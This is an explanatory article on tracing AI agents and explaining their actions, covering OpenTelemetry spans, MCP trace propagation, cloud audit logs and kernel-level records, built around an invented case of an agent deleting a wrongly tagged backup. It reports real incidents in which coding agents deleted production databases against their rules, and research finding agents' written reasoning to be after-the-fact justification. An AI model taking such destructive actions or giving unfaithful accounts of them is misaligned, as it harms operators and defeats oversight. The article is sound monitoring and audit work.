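# Tracing what AI agents do and explaining why they did it

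## What does an agent leave behind when it acts, and what counts as explaining the action?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, a surrounding program carries it out through a tool and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Organisations use agents to write software, handle customer requests and maintain computer systems, often with no person approving each step. Tracing an agent means recording what it does and linking the records so someone can reconstruct the run. Explaining an action means saying why the agent took it. The basic methods of tracing come from conventional software engineering. Explanation is harder because even a complete record of what an agent did can be consistent with several explanations of why.

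### The agent loop and its records

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The program around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts about the working environment and the user's request. The model then returns either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured request to run something outside the model, such as a web search, a shell command or a cloud operation. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model returns a message. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls, each of which lengthens the prompt. When the prompt gets too long, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version, so the model may no longer have the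 full history.

In Bolin's sample, one pass through the loop adds three items to the prompt. The first is a reasoning item, which contains a short summary in plain English and a block of encrypted text that OpenAI decrypts on its own servers. The second is the tool call, with the tool's name and exact arguments (a command to print a README file). The third is the output, which has the same identifier as the call so that a reader can match the two. Whoever runs the agent can therefore read the command and its result word for word, but can read only a summary of the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts.

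Three more terms come from ordinary software monitoring. OpenTelemetry, an open standard, defines them in its *Observability primer*. A log is a time-stamped list of events written by one program. A span is one timed operation, such as a database query, with a pointer to the operation that started it (the next section covers its format). A trace is the set of linked spans belonging to one request or, here, to one agent run. Log entries alone usually lack context, such as where a call came from, and the links in a trace supply it. The standard's *Overview* calls those links "causal relationships", but only in the sense that one operation called another, so they don't explain why a model chose to make the call.

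### An invented example: the deleted backup

Later sections return to the following invented case. A company gives a maintenance agent access to its ticket system and cloud storage, and asks it to cut the monthly storage bill. At 14:02 the agent opens a ticket in which an engineer has written that anything tagged "temp" can be deleted. At 14:03 it lists the name, size, age and tags of every object in storage. The largest object is a backup of the orders database, which a colleague's script had tagged "temp" by mistake some weeks earlier. At 14:05 the agent deletes the backup and reports a lower bill. The next morning the orders database fails, and an engineer cannot restore it because there is no other backup.

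Four systems hold records of those three minutes.

| Record | What an investigator finds in it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent application | The request, the ticket text and the listing as the model received them, the delete call with its arguments and result, any reasoning text the provider releases | Effects that no tool output reported |
| Ticket system | The ticket's author, wording and edits; the time the agent's account opened it | What the agent did with the text |
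| Machine the agent ran on | The processes and commands that ran, the files they touched, a network connection to the cloud provider at 14:05 | The request and the ticket behind the command |
| Cloud audit log | The identity that made the request, the time, the delete operation, the object, the network address | Everything that led up to the request |

The cloud audit log is the most authoritative of these on the deletion itself, but it gives the least information about the background. A sample entry in AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* lists the user's identity and session, the time to the second, the operation, the source address, the command-line tool and the request parameters, but has no field for a reason. The agent appears only as a principal, the identity to which the system attributes an action. If people or other agents share that account, the entry may not show which of them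 acted.

In the example, one company owns all four records and can compare them, but often the damage falls on somebody else. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that floods an outside service with requests. The service's operator has a record of the traffic but nothing linking it to the account behind it. Even with all four records, an investigator who looks only at the afternoon of the deletion will miss the mistake that made it harmful, because the faulty tag was added weeks earlier under a different identity.

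Real incidents follow a similar pattern. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes how a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live data of a rental-software company, which then had a 30-hour outage. Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) relays the chief executive's account that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch.

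If the company in the example had used an ordinary clean-up script, the backup would still have been lost, but an engineer could have explained the loss in a minute by finding the line that deletes every object tagged "temp". The same line shows that the script would not have deleted the backup without the tag. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes conventional programs as fully analysable from their code. This is an overstatement for large software systems, which regularly behave in ways their owners don't expect, but the contrast with agents holds. An agent's code contains the loop and the list of tools. The model chooses which tool to call, and on what, at run time, and the same input can lead to a different path on the next run. The paper gives an example close to the storage case, in which an agent takes the phrase "clean up old records" as permission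 for a bulk deletion, an interpretation that appears nowhere in the code.

### Four questions about one deletion

"Why did the agent delete the backup?" combines several questions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, separates three of them: what happened, what influenced the outcome, and what evidence supports it. A fourth is what the agent was trying to achieve.

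We can answer the first question almost completely from the records, which show that the agent's account deleted the orders backup at 14:05, two minutes after listing the storage. The second question is whether the agent would have left the backup alone if the ticket had been worded differently, the tag had been absent, or the file had been small. The third is whether the ticket and the tag, taken at face value, warrant deleting the backup. That is a matter of judgement, and a person who never saw the agent run could make it.

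The agent's aim could have been to save money within the company's rules or to cut the bill by any means available, and the deletion fits both. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating the motives of AI models, calls this a many-to-one problem because many motivations are compatible with the same behaviour. It uses "motivation" in a deliberately thin sense, to mean a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations. A single deletion could hardly establish a motivation in that sense, so investigators need further tests.

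### Influence and support

The second and third questions are the easiest to confuse, and Wang and colleagues define exact terms for telling them apart. A step *uses* an item if the harness supplied the item to it. A step *depends on* an item if the step would have had different arguments, or otherwise gone differently, had the item been absent or different. An item *triggers* a step if it is the reason the step happened at all. An item *supports* a step if its content, taken as given, makes the step's precondition credible enough to meet a threshold fixed in advance, as judged by a third party who reads only the two contents.

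At 14:03 the harness passed the model the whole listing, so the agent's log proves that the deletion step consumed every name, size, age and tag in the storage. The log doesn't prove which of these details the step depended on because, as Wang and colleagues put it, a step may consume ten artifacts and depend on one.

Now suppose the agent also keeps notes between sessions, and one of them contains the false statement "finance has threatened to shut down the project over storage costs". Because of this note, the agent deletes the backup, which it would otherwise have left for a person to check. The note caused the deletion but does not justify it, since even a real threat from finance would be no reason to think the backup was disposable. Wang and colleagues use the same kind of case, a false memory that drives an action, to show why a record of causes cannot also serve as a record of justifications.

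False information can still support an action on this definition, so falsehood alone does not disqualify the note. The "temp" tag was also false, since the backup was not temporary, but the tag and the ticket together support the deletion because a reader who accepted both would agree that the object could be deleted. The failed restore then *invalidates* that support. The support stays in the record, but nobody may rely on it any longer. Information can also support an action without influencing it. A retention policy permitting the deletion of old backups would support the agent's action even if the agent had never opened the policy.

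These relations have to be established in different ways. The harness can log use directly. It cannot log dependence at any level of detail, because dependence is a claim about runs that did not take place. Establishing it requires replaying the run with something removed, or tracking how information flowed through the run. Triggers are an exception, because the harness can log the cause when it starts a step itself in response to an event, such as an automatic retry after an error. A human or a model has to judge support. Wang and colleagues class anything the agent asserts about its own sources or reasons as "declared", the weakest grade. They therefore advise a company that expects to be audited to keep the log at the level of steps rather than log everything, and to spend its money on the means to replay runs and on a protocol for judging evidence.

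### Trace-faithful and causally faithful explanations

An explanation of an agent's action is trace-faithful if it agrees with what the trace records. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed to produce such explanations. The system splits the user's goal into requirements. At each step, it notes whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled and whether anything in the trace supports that. For every yes, it must cite a specific place in the trace. When the researchers instead just asked a language model to explain a raw trace, human evaluators rejected 46% of the resulting narratives as unfaithful to it.

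An explanation is causally faithful if it names the factors that produced the action. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) measures this by inserting a detail into the model's input and comparing its decision before, *Y*, with its decision after, *Y′*. Influence, *I*, is 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 otherwise. Mention, *M*, is 1 if the model's explanation cites the detail and 0 otherwise. The explanation is faithful when *I* = *M*, and the score for a dataset is the correlation between *I* and *M*.

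One explanation of the storage case is that the agent deleted the backup because the ticket allowed the deletion of anything tagged "temp" and the backup had that tag. The trace supports each part of this, since the ticket has that wording, the listing shows the tag, and the deletion came after both. Under Vineis and colleagues' scheme, the step would count as grounded in external evidence and would not be flagged, because their method is meant to compare behaviour with the recorded evidence, not to judge whether the outcome was correct.

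Suppose engineers then rebuild the situation in a test copy, take the tag off the backup, and run the agent twenty times from the moment before it read the listing. In nineteen runs it deletes the backup anyway. The tag made almost no difference, and something else, perhaps the file's size, caused the deletion. The explanation is still trace-faithful, but it is causally wrong, and a company that acted on it would correct its tags and still lose the next large backup. If the agent had instead kept the backup in nineteen of the twenty runs, the same explanation would have been a good one. The four records from the day of the deletion could be identical in both cases.

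Tests that vary one factor at a time can miss real causes. If the tag and the size would each have been enough alone, removing just one changes nothing, and the investigator will conclude that neither mattered.

Experiments on real models suggest that the gap occurs in practice. *Project Ariadne* (2026) made an agent start its reasoning from a premise denying human-caused climate change, and its final answer barely changed (similarity score 0.97). The paper concludes that the written reasoning was justification after the fact. This conclusion may be premature, because the agent could have corrected the planted premise later in its reasoning, in which case some of the reasoning did affect the answer. For larger models, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites contrary evidence and describes the written reasoning as having a causal link to the output.

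When the founder of PocketOS asked the company's agent why it had deleted the data, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands and added, "I violated every principle I was given", according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*. An investigator can check the quoted rule against the agent's instructions. The rule is about commands for git, a tool that manages versions of code, but the agent had deleted a database. The agent's admission only describes the deletion as a breach of the rules and doesn't explain what made the agent choose it.

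## How does an application record an agent's steps?

The agent application has its own record of the deleted backup only if somebody has added code that writes an entry whenever the agent calls the model or a tool. Engineers call this code instrumentation, and it is usually in the harness.

### Opening and closing a span

Instrumentation wraps each call in a few extra lines of code. Just before the call, the code opens a span with an identifier and a start time, and attaches attributes, which are named values such as the model requested. When the result comes back, the code adds details such as the number of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) and closes the span, which sets the end time. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) gives a short working example for calls to Anthropic's Claude models. If a call fails, the example code stores the type of error,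 marks the span as failed and still closes it.

The tracing library links the spans by nesting. While a span is open, the library treats it as the current one, and any new span stores the current span's identifier as its parent. If the harness keeps one span open for the whole run, each model call and tool call becomes its child.

After a span closes, a component called an exporter sends it to a database where engineers can search it. A span that never closes is normally not sent, so if a step crashes the application, the trace may lack the step an investigator wants. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. If a library decides whether to keep a trace when the run starts, it can use only the information available then. Holloran lists the operation, the provider and the server's address as the basis for this decision, and none of them shows whether the run will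 delete a backup.

Developers also have to choose how much a span should cover. Client libraries often retry a failed request automatically, and Holloran advises putting the retries inside the span. Otherwise the successful attempt looks like a fast call, even though the user first waited through a failure. A span that includes the retries records the full wait, but several attempts can appear as a single call.

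A company rarely has to write all of this instrumentation itself. Some agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) have it built in, while others rely on outside tools, according to OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability*. Among ready-made coding agents, VS Code Copilot exports full traces, Claude Code has traces in beta, and Codex exports log events and metrics, according to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*.

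Supporting a new framework is slow because engineers have to find places in its code to attach the instrumentation, match its operations to standard names, test the result and repair it when the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which a team of agents does much of this work, while engineers review the plan and the finished code.

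### The conventions for generative AI

Two developers can write valid spans that use different names for the same thing. OpenTelemetry therefore publishes semantic conventions, which standardize the names of operations and attributes so that software from different makers can read the same trace. For AI systems, its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models. Four operations matter most for following an agent.

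| Operation | What the span covers | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|
| `create_agent` | Setting up an agent, usually on a remote service | The agent's name, identifier, version and description; the model |
| `invoke_agent` | One run of the agent | The agent's name, identifier and version; the conversation's identifier |
| `chat` | One call to a model | The model requested and the model that answered; settings; token counts; the reason the model stopped |
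| `execute_tool` | One tool call | The tool's name and type; the call's identifier; the arguments and result, if someone has opted in |

A model call has two attributes for the model's name because an application may request a general name, such as `gpt-4`, and the provider may use a dated version, such as `gpt-4-0613`. An investigator needs the dated version to rerun the step. The settings also help, although reusing the seed, a number that initialises the model's random choices, makes the same result more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

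If an agent runs on another company's service, the caller's `invoke_agent` span records the time and outcome of the request. The agent's model calls and tool calls appear only if the service exports them. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added trace export to its developer platform in October 2026. The feature is in public beta and covers the agents that Anthropic hosts.

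### The deleted backup as a trace

The agent in the storage example runs inside the company's own program, so its trace needs no `create_agent` span. Suppose it has three tools, for reading tickets, listing storage and deleting objects. Its run might then produce these eight spans:

```
invoke_agent storage-maintenance   14:02:06   188 s
├── chat model-a                   14:02:06     5 s    1,900 in      70 out   tool_calls
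├── execute_tool read_ticket       14:02:11     1 s   call_01
├── chat model-a                   14:02:12    51 s    2,350 in   2,600 out   tool_calls
├── execute_tool list_objects      14:03:03    14 s   call_02
├── chat model-a                   14:03:17   106 s   41,200 in   5,400 out   tool_calls
├── execute_tool delete_object     14:05:03     2 s   call_03
└── chat model-a                   14:05:05     9 s   46,660 in     240 out   stop
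```

Each line gives the span's name, start time and duration. For model calls, the remaining columns show the number of tokens read, the number written, and whether the model stopped because it requested a tool or because it had finished. For tool calls, the last column is the call's identifier.

All seven lower spans have the `invoke_agent` span as their parent. The deletion is therefore a sibling of the model call that requested it, and the parent link doesn't show which model call that was. The call identifier does, because the request in the model's output and the tool span both contain `call_03`. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (Anhaia, 2026) also uses this identifier to match tools with requests. But the standard leaves out the model's output by default, including its copy of the identifier. A reader then has to rely on the order of the spans, which is enough here but becomes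 ambiguous when several model calls run in parallel.

### Why the text is missing by default

A trace includes prompts, outputs, tool arguments and tool results only if a developer turns on content recording. The setting defaults to `NO_CONTENT`, and its other values put the text on the spans, in separate events, or in both. Recording is off by default mainly because the text often includes personal or confidential data. Holloran adds that a company's tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database.

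Size is another reason. The attribute for input messages holds the chat history that the model received, so each new call stores the earlier messages again. In the storage trace, the inputs to the four model calls total 92,110 tokens, although the finished conversation has only 46,900. A run with hundreds of tool calls would store its first messages hundreds of times, and many tracing databases limit the size of an attribute. Earlier versions of the conventions recorded each message as a separate event, but Greptime (2026), a database company, explains that long conversations then produced many small events that were hard to search. Holloran notes that, for production systems, the conventions suggest uploading the text to separate storage.

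An investigator could learn a good deal from the tree above, even though it contains no text. The agent read a ticket, listed the storage, and then ran a deletion at 14:05:03, which ended without a reported error. The input grew by 38,850 tokens between the second and third model calls. The model's previous output could account for about 2,600 of these, so the listing was probably very long. The model then wrote 5,400 tokens before the deletion, far more than a delete request needs, which suggests that it reasoned at length. The conventions include a separate count for reasoning tokens, which could confirm this but would not show what the reasoning was about.

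The tree doesn't show which object the agent deleted, what the ticket said or which tags the backup had. The cloud audit log and the ticket system can supply the first two. The tags are harder to recover because they disappeared along with the backup. Unless another system logged the tagging weeks earlier, the only other copy was in the listing that the model read, and the company chose not to store that text. Turning on text recording after the incident would only help with future runs.

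Tool names matter more when the text is missing. If the company had given its agent a single tool for running commands, all three tool spans would read `execute_tool run_command`, and the trace would not show that the agent had deleted anything.

Even when a trace includes message text, it can be incomplete. The conventions allow instrumentation to shorten or filter messages. They also put the standing instructions and tool descriptions in separate attributes, and advise against recording full tool descriptions by default because they can be large. A stored conversation may therefore lack something the model read that affected its choice.

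### An unfinished standard

As of 4 December 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* had the status "Development" and said that the project would update its transition plan before marking the conventions as stable. Business Tech Navigator, a technology website, reported a stable release in June 2026, but the project's own pages don't support this.

In June, version 1.42.0 of OpenTelemetry's general conventions moved all the definitions for generative AI to their own repository. According to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), this was done so that the working group could revise them without waiting for the general release cycle. OpenTelemetry's own notice, *Moved*, confirms the new location and doesn't mention a stable version. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, checked the new repository on 21 August and found the label "Development" and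 no official release. In December, Holloran found the same label on everything in it. Business Tech Navigator may have mistaken the new repository for a finished standard.

Investigators may therefore find different names for the same thing in traces from different months or libraries. For example, version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. The list of attributes in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, which the project has since moved, uses `cache_creation` for tokens that a provider stores for reuse, while Holloran's code uses `cache_write`. Under the transition plan, libraries that follow version 1.36 or earlier should keep their old names until a user opts in to the new ones, so one company can easily have both. A search for the new name will then miss records that use the old one, without warning.

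Values with the same name can also differ in meaning. Under the conventions, the number of input tokens includes cached tokens, which the provider has stored from an earlier request to avoid processing them again. OpenAI's figure includes them, but Anthropic's excludes them. If a call reads 50,000 tokens, 45,000 of them from the cache, a developer who copies each provider's figure will record 50,000 for OpenAI and 5,000 for Anthropic. In the storage trace, the same mistake could hide the jump in input tokens that points to a long listing.

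*OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, describes further faults in tools that claim to follow the standard. Some use nonstandard names or values of the wrong type, and some emit the same span twice. A duplicate span for `delete_object` would make one deletion look like two. An investigator should therefore run the instrumentation on a task with known steps, and compare the output with those steps, before relying on a trace.

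### AgentTrace

OpenTelemetry's conventions are organised around operations, and recording the model's text is optional. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad et al., 2026) proposes a logging scheme with three categories: operational events, such as running a tool; cognitive events, such as the reasoning a model writes; and contextual events, such as an exchange with an outside system. In the storage example, the delete call would be an operational event, any reasoning about the ticket would be a cognitive event, and the request to the cloud provider would be a contextual event. An investigator could then check whether the reasoning mentioned the "temp" tag before the delete call went out.

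"Cognitive" is too strong a word for what a log can record. The application can store only the reasoning text that the provider releases, and even a full chain of thought would be the agent's own account of its reasons. A good test of the scheme would be to give investigators the same failed runs with and without the cognitive events and compare how often they find a cause that reruns then confirm.

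### One successful step

A trace contains only what the instrumentation could capture. Some companies put the instrumentation in a gateway, a server that forwards requests to model providers. Wang points out that a gateway misses tools that the agent runs locally and any calls that don't pass through it. Instrumentation inside the harness covers those tools, but it usually records only their inputs and outputs.

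Suppose the storage agent had a general command tool and used it to run a colleague's clean-up script. The instrumentation opens a span and the tool starts the script. Fourteen seconds later, the tool returns "done" and an exit code of 0, which conventionally means success. If text capture is on, the span holds the script's name, the duration and the word "done". In those fourteen seconds, the script may have deleted four hundred objects, read a file of passwords or started a second program that is still running. The harness received none of this information, so the trace shows one successful step.

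A trace may also record a failed tool call as a success. Many tools catch their own errors and return the error message as ordinary text, so that the model can read it and try something else. Unless the instrumentation checks for this, it closes the span without an error. If the trace also leaves out the text of tool results, a deletion that the cloud provider refused looks the same as one that worked.

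A developer could also instrument the script and pass it the trace's identifier, so that its steps appear under the tool's span. This is only practical for programs the company can change. For other programs, the record has to come from the operating system or from the services the program contacted. An engineer who read only the trace would see one command and miss the four hundred deletions listed in the cloud audit log.

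## How are the records joined across services and cloud accounts?

The clean-up script's four hundred deletions are in the cloud audit log, and the command that started the script is in the agent's trace. An engineer can reliably connect the two only if both records contain the same value. For ordinary web services, programmers do this with context propagation, which means sending a trace's identifier with each request. Agents use the same method, but more of their work passes through systems that drop the identifier or never record it.

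### Passing the identifier along

Suppose the storage agent's delete tool runs on a separate tool server, which in turn calls the cloud provider. The harness opens the `delete_object` span and adds a header, a line of information about the request, to what it sends to the tool server:

```
traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

The example comes from W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), the web standard that lets tracing tools from different makers read each other's identifiers. The header has four fields of hexadecimal digits:

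| Field | Digits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `version` | 2 | The version of the format, currently 00 |
| `trace-id` | 32 | The whole trace; it stays the same at every step |
| `parent-id` | 16 | The span that sent this request; it changes at every step |
| `trace-flags` | 2 | 01 if the caller may have recorded the request, 00 if it did not |

The tool server reads the header, opens a new span with the same `trace-id`, and stores the `parent-id` as that span's parent. When it calls the next service, it sends the same `trace-id`, with its own span's identifier as the new `parent-id`. Instrumentation libraries usually do this automatically, according to OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation*. They can also write the `trace-id` and the span's identifier into log entries, so a search for the `trace-id` finds those entries too.

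Each program exports its spans separately, and they may arrive in any order. The collecting system groups them by `trace-id` and places each one under its parent, which rebuilds the tree. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) traces the idea back to X-Trace, which passed identifying data across protocols, and Dapper, which reconstructed the paths of requests through large services.

If a request arrives without a valid header, the receiving program starts a new trace with a new `trace-id`. This causes no error, so nobody notices at the time. An investigator later finds two traces that each look complete, with no link between them.

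### Trace identifiers in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. MCP messages can travel over the web or pass directly between two programs on one machine, where there are no web headers. The trace identifier therefore goes inside the message, in a field for extra information:

```
"params": {
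  "name": "delete_object",
  "arguments": {"name": "orders-backup"},
  "_meta": {"traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01"}
}
```

Some Model Context Protocol (MCP) software passed trace context between programs before the specification mentioned it. The MCP project documented the key names because other developers might have chosen different ones, such as `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, and broken the link between records. The specification of 28 July 2026 includes the agreed names. A trace can now start in the agent's application, continue through the tool server to whatever that server calls, and appear as a single tree, according to the project's release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

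The same release made the trace identifier more important by removing sessions. Previously, a tool server on the web could give each client a session identifier to repeat on every request, which let the server's operator group that client's calls. Now each request includes the client's name and version, according to the Model Context Protocol project's final announcement. Two agents running the same software will usually send the same name and version, so the operator needs something else to tell their calls apart.

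### Where the chain breaks for agents

A tool server can receive the trace identifier without using it. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* describes a software kit that passes the trace keys through unchanged, but the server's developer must connect them to a tracing system. Langfuse's *MCP Tracing* warns that client and server produce separate traces by default. The agent's trace then shows a `delete_object` span with nothing beneath it, even if the server made twenty cloud requests.

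Companies often break the trace deliberately where their systems meet outside services. OpenTelemetry suggests that they consider withholding internal identifiers from services they don't control, because the identifiers can reveal how a company's systems fit together. It also suggests ignoring identifiers from untrusted callers, who could forge them. A matching `trace-id` is therefore good evidence of a connection inside one company, but it doesn't prove who sent a request from outside.

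When an agent clicks a button on a web page, the page's own code sends the resulting requests, often to several other sites. A harness could try to add the header to all of these requests, but W3C cautions that a request may fail if the receiving site restricts which headers it accepts. Without the header, the request looks like an ordinary visitor's in the site's log.

Work that runs later can lose its link to the trace, even inside one company. If the storage agent queues a deletion and another program carries it out an hour later, the original request is over and its span has closed. The developer has to save the identifiers with the job and restore them when it runs. Arize, a company that makes tracing tools, recommends doing this for any background work. MCP has an optional extension for long jobs, in which the server immediately returns a handle that the client uses to check progress.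 If both sides log the handle, it can link their records.

A broken connection can also make one decision look like two. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, under the July specification a client that loses the connection before a result arrives must resend the call with a new request identifier. The server's log then has two deletion calls, although the model generated only one.

A handoff between agents can be traced like any other request if the first agent's harness sends the header and the second's reads it. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, reserves the same key names as MCP for this purpose. But agents also pass work through tickets, files and shared notes. If one agent writes a ticket on Monday and another acts on it on Thursday, no request connects them, and the `trace-id` survives only if the first agent's software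 stored it in the ticket. Wang and colleagues list the tracing of information between agents as an open problem in the field. The storage example has the same gap, because a script added the "temp" tag weeks before the agent read it.

### What a cloud audit log records

A cloud provider writes its audit log even if the agent's developers have added no instrumentation. CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, would show which account deleted the backup, when and from where, but not why. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* lists every field, and none is for a `trace-id`, so the entry would have no place for the storage agent's `traceparent` header.

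CloudTrail records the time a request finished, according to the clock of the AWS machine that handled it. If the request's parameters exceed 100 KB, CloudTrail normally omits them entirely.

A company can configure CloudTrail to store an object's tags with its entries, but AWS does not add tags to events about deleted resources. The entry for the deletion would not include the "temp" tag. Entries can also arrive late, and CloudTrail then notes the reason.

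When one action involves two AWS accounts, such as when Bob uses an encryption key that belongs to Alice's account, each account gets its own log entry. Both entries have the same `sharedEventID`, so an investigator can match them.

Google Cloud's *AuditLog* has similar fields under different names for the service, the method, the resource and the caller's authentication details. It also has a field for the resource's original state, which could help with a lost tag if the service fills it in.

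Providers have begun to log some agents' tool calls as well. A sample from AWS includes two CloudTrail entries, one for an MCP tool call and one for a cloud operation that took place while a tool was running. The first entry has asterisks in place of the content of the tool's result, so an investigator can see that the call succeeded but not what the agent read.

Microsoft keeps a fuller record for its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems. According to Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions*, the agent automatically logs nine types of event to a database that engineers can query, including model calls, tool calls, cloud commands, handoffs between agents, and people's decisions to approve or reject an action. Every event has a trace identifier, so an engineer can filter by it and sort by time to follow one request from start to finish. Tool events include the arguments and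 the output, so this kind of log would have preserved the storage agent's listing with the "temp" tag.

The fields Microsoft describes for a model call cover the agent, the model, the conversation and the number of tokens, but include no reasoning text. An engineer could use the table to establish what the agent had read before it acted, but would have to infer why it acted, even though Microsoft says these logs show what the agent did, "when, and why".

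### Who acted?

Companies often give several agents and people the same service account, because one set of permissions is easier to manage than several. *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?* (Ellin, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks an agent to list some storage. CloudTrail attributes the request to something like `agentcore-bot`, with no mention of the person. Ellin's employer, Teleport, sells identity software, but any company that uses a shared role has this problem.

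The simplest remedy is to give each agent its own identity. On AWS, the identity can be a role, which is a set of permissions that a program takes on by obtaining temporary credentials. The program chooses a name for each session, and CloudTrail includes that name in its entries. If the harness obtains new credentials for every run and uses the `trace-id` as the session name, an investigator can find every cloud request the run made with those credentials.

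A separate role identifies the agent but not the user it was working for. To identify both, an application can use delegated credentials, which combine the agent's role with the user's identity. AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* describes how the application obtains a token that identifies the user and presents part of it when requesting the role's credentials. CloudTrail can then record the role and the user in the same entry. Some AWS services also check the user's permissions before allowing a request, while others check only the role's.

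AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* describes several fields that help to separate agents, people and outside companies:

| Field | What it identifies | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Session name | Whatever the program chose, such as a run | Only as reliable as the program that sets it |
| `sourceIdentity` | The original user, even after one role takes on another | AWS does not control the value |
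| `onBehalfOf` | The person whose identity the session includes | Not all AWS services log it |
| `invokedBy` | The AWS service that made the request | Does not identify the agent using the service |
| `invokedByDelegate` | An outside company with temporary access | Gives the company's account, not its agent |

The `invokedByDelegate` field can prevent a serious mistake about who acted. In AWS's example, an outside company works through a role named Alice, and without that field the entry would look like Alice's own action. The `sourceIdentity` field needs protection because anyone who can choose its value can enter another person's name. In *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, AWS therefore tells companies to control how users provide it.

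AWS also marks requests that come through the MCP servers it manages. Companies can use the marks in their access rules to treat actions driven by AI differently from those started by people, for instance by blocking deletions that arrive through MCP. The marks don't identify individual agents, and an agent that runs the ordinary command-line tool bypasses those servers.

Even a complete identity record can imply more responsibility than it proves. If the storage agent had used delegated credentials, the record would show that it deleted the backup on behalf of the employee who asked for a lower bill, even though that employee never asked anyone to delete a backup.

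### Joining the trace to the deletion

Suppose the company has a second agent that deletes test data from storage in a different cloud account, and that storage also contains an object named `orders-backup`. Both agents share the identity `automation`. Their delete tools take only an object's name, because a configuration file determines which storage they act on. The company records tool arguments, so both traces contain the object's name.

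The audit log for the production account has one relevant entry:

```
14:05:04   DeleteObject   orders-backup   automation   request R-81
```

The tracing database has two spans that might match it:

| Agent | Tool | Start | End | Object | Request ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `storage-maintenance` | `delete_object` | 14:05:03 | 14:05:05 | `orders-backup` | R-81 |
| `test-cleanup` | `delete_object` | 14:05:04 | 14:05:05 | `orders-backup` | R-95 |

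The cloud service generates a request identifier, returns it with the response and writes it in the audit entry. AWS recommends using such values to match the response to the audit entry. The maintenance agent's span has the request identifier R-81, so that agent deleted the production backup. The investigator can then follow the call identifier, `call_03`, back to the model output that requested the deletion.

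The request identifier can join the records only if the delete tool copies it from the response onto the tool's span. If the connection fails before the response arrives, the backup may be gone while the span has no request identifier. A session name that contains the `trace-id` would still identify the run, because the session name belongs to the credentials the agent used for the request.

Now suppose the tool never saved the request identifiers. The investigator has only the time and the object's name, and both spans match these. A program that picks the span with the closest start time will choose `test-cleanup`, which started in the same second as the audit entry, over `storage-maintenance`, which started a second earlier. The company would then restrict the wrong agent and leave the other free to delete another large backup. Small differences between clocks make such errors more likely,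 since the audit entry uses the cloud provider's clock and the spans use the clocks of the agents' machines.

Wong and Chen argue that a false attribution can do more damage than an explicit "unknown". Their software, which matches agents' commands to processes on one machine, makes a link only if exactly one candidate fits. With two matching spans, the same rule would leave the deletion unattributed. But they found that the rule can still produce a false match when evidence is missing. If sampling had discarded the maintenance agent's trace, `test-cleanup` would be the only candidate, and the rule would link the deletion to it.

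The investigator could check the result against the test account's audit log, which records a deletion at 14:05:04. That entry accounts for the only delete call that `test-cleanup` made, so the production deletion came from something else that uses the `automation` identity. If the maintenance agent's trace is missing, the production deletion could also have come from a colleague who ran the command by hand.

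## How can the operating system show what the agent's own log misses?

When the storage agent ran its colleague's clean-up script, the harness received only the word "done" and an exit code. But a program has to make a system call, a request to the kernel at the core of the operating system, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or uses the network. A log of these calls would show whether the script read the file of passwords or started a second program, even though nobody had instrumented the script.

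### Declared actions and observed effects

Wong and Chen separate what an agent's software declares from what the machine observes. A tool call in a trace is a declaration, which shows that the model requested a command but not whether the command ran or what it did. A system call is an observed effect, but it has no field for the tool call that caused it. If three agents work on one machine and a file disappears, an investigator can use kernel data to identify the process that deleted it, but still has to work out which agent started that process.

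One action in an agent's log can cover a lot of activity. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran Codex on 77 tasks with three models and recorded its system calls and network traffic. One task was to find invented references in a bibliography. The agent's log shows a single action, running a short piece of code that looked up seven titles, while the system record shows 35 connections to Crossref, a database of publications.

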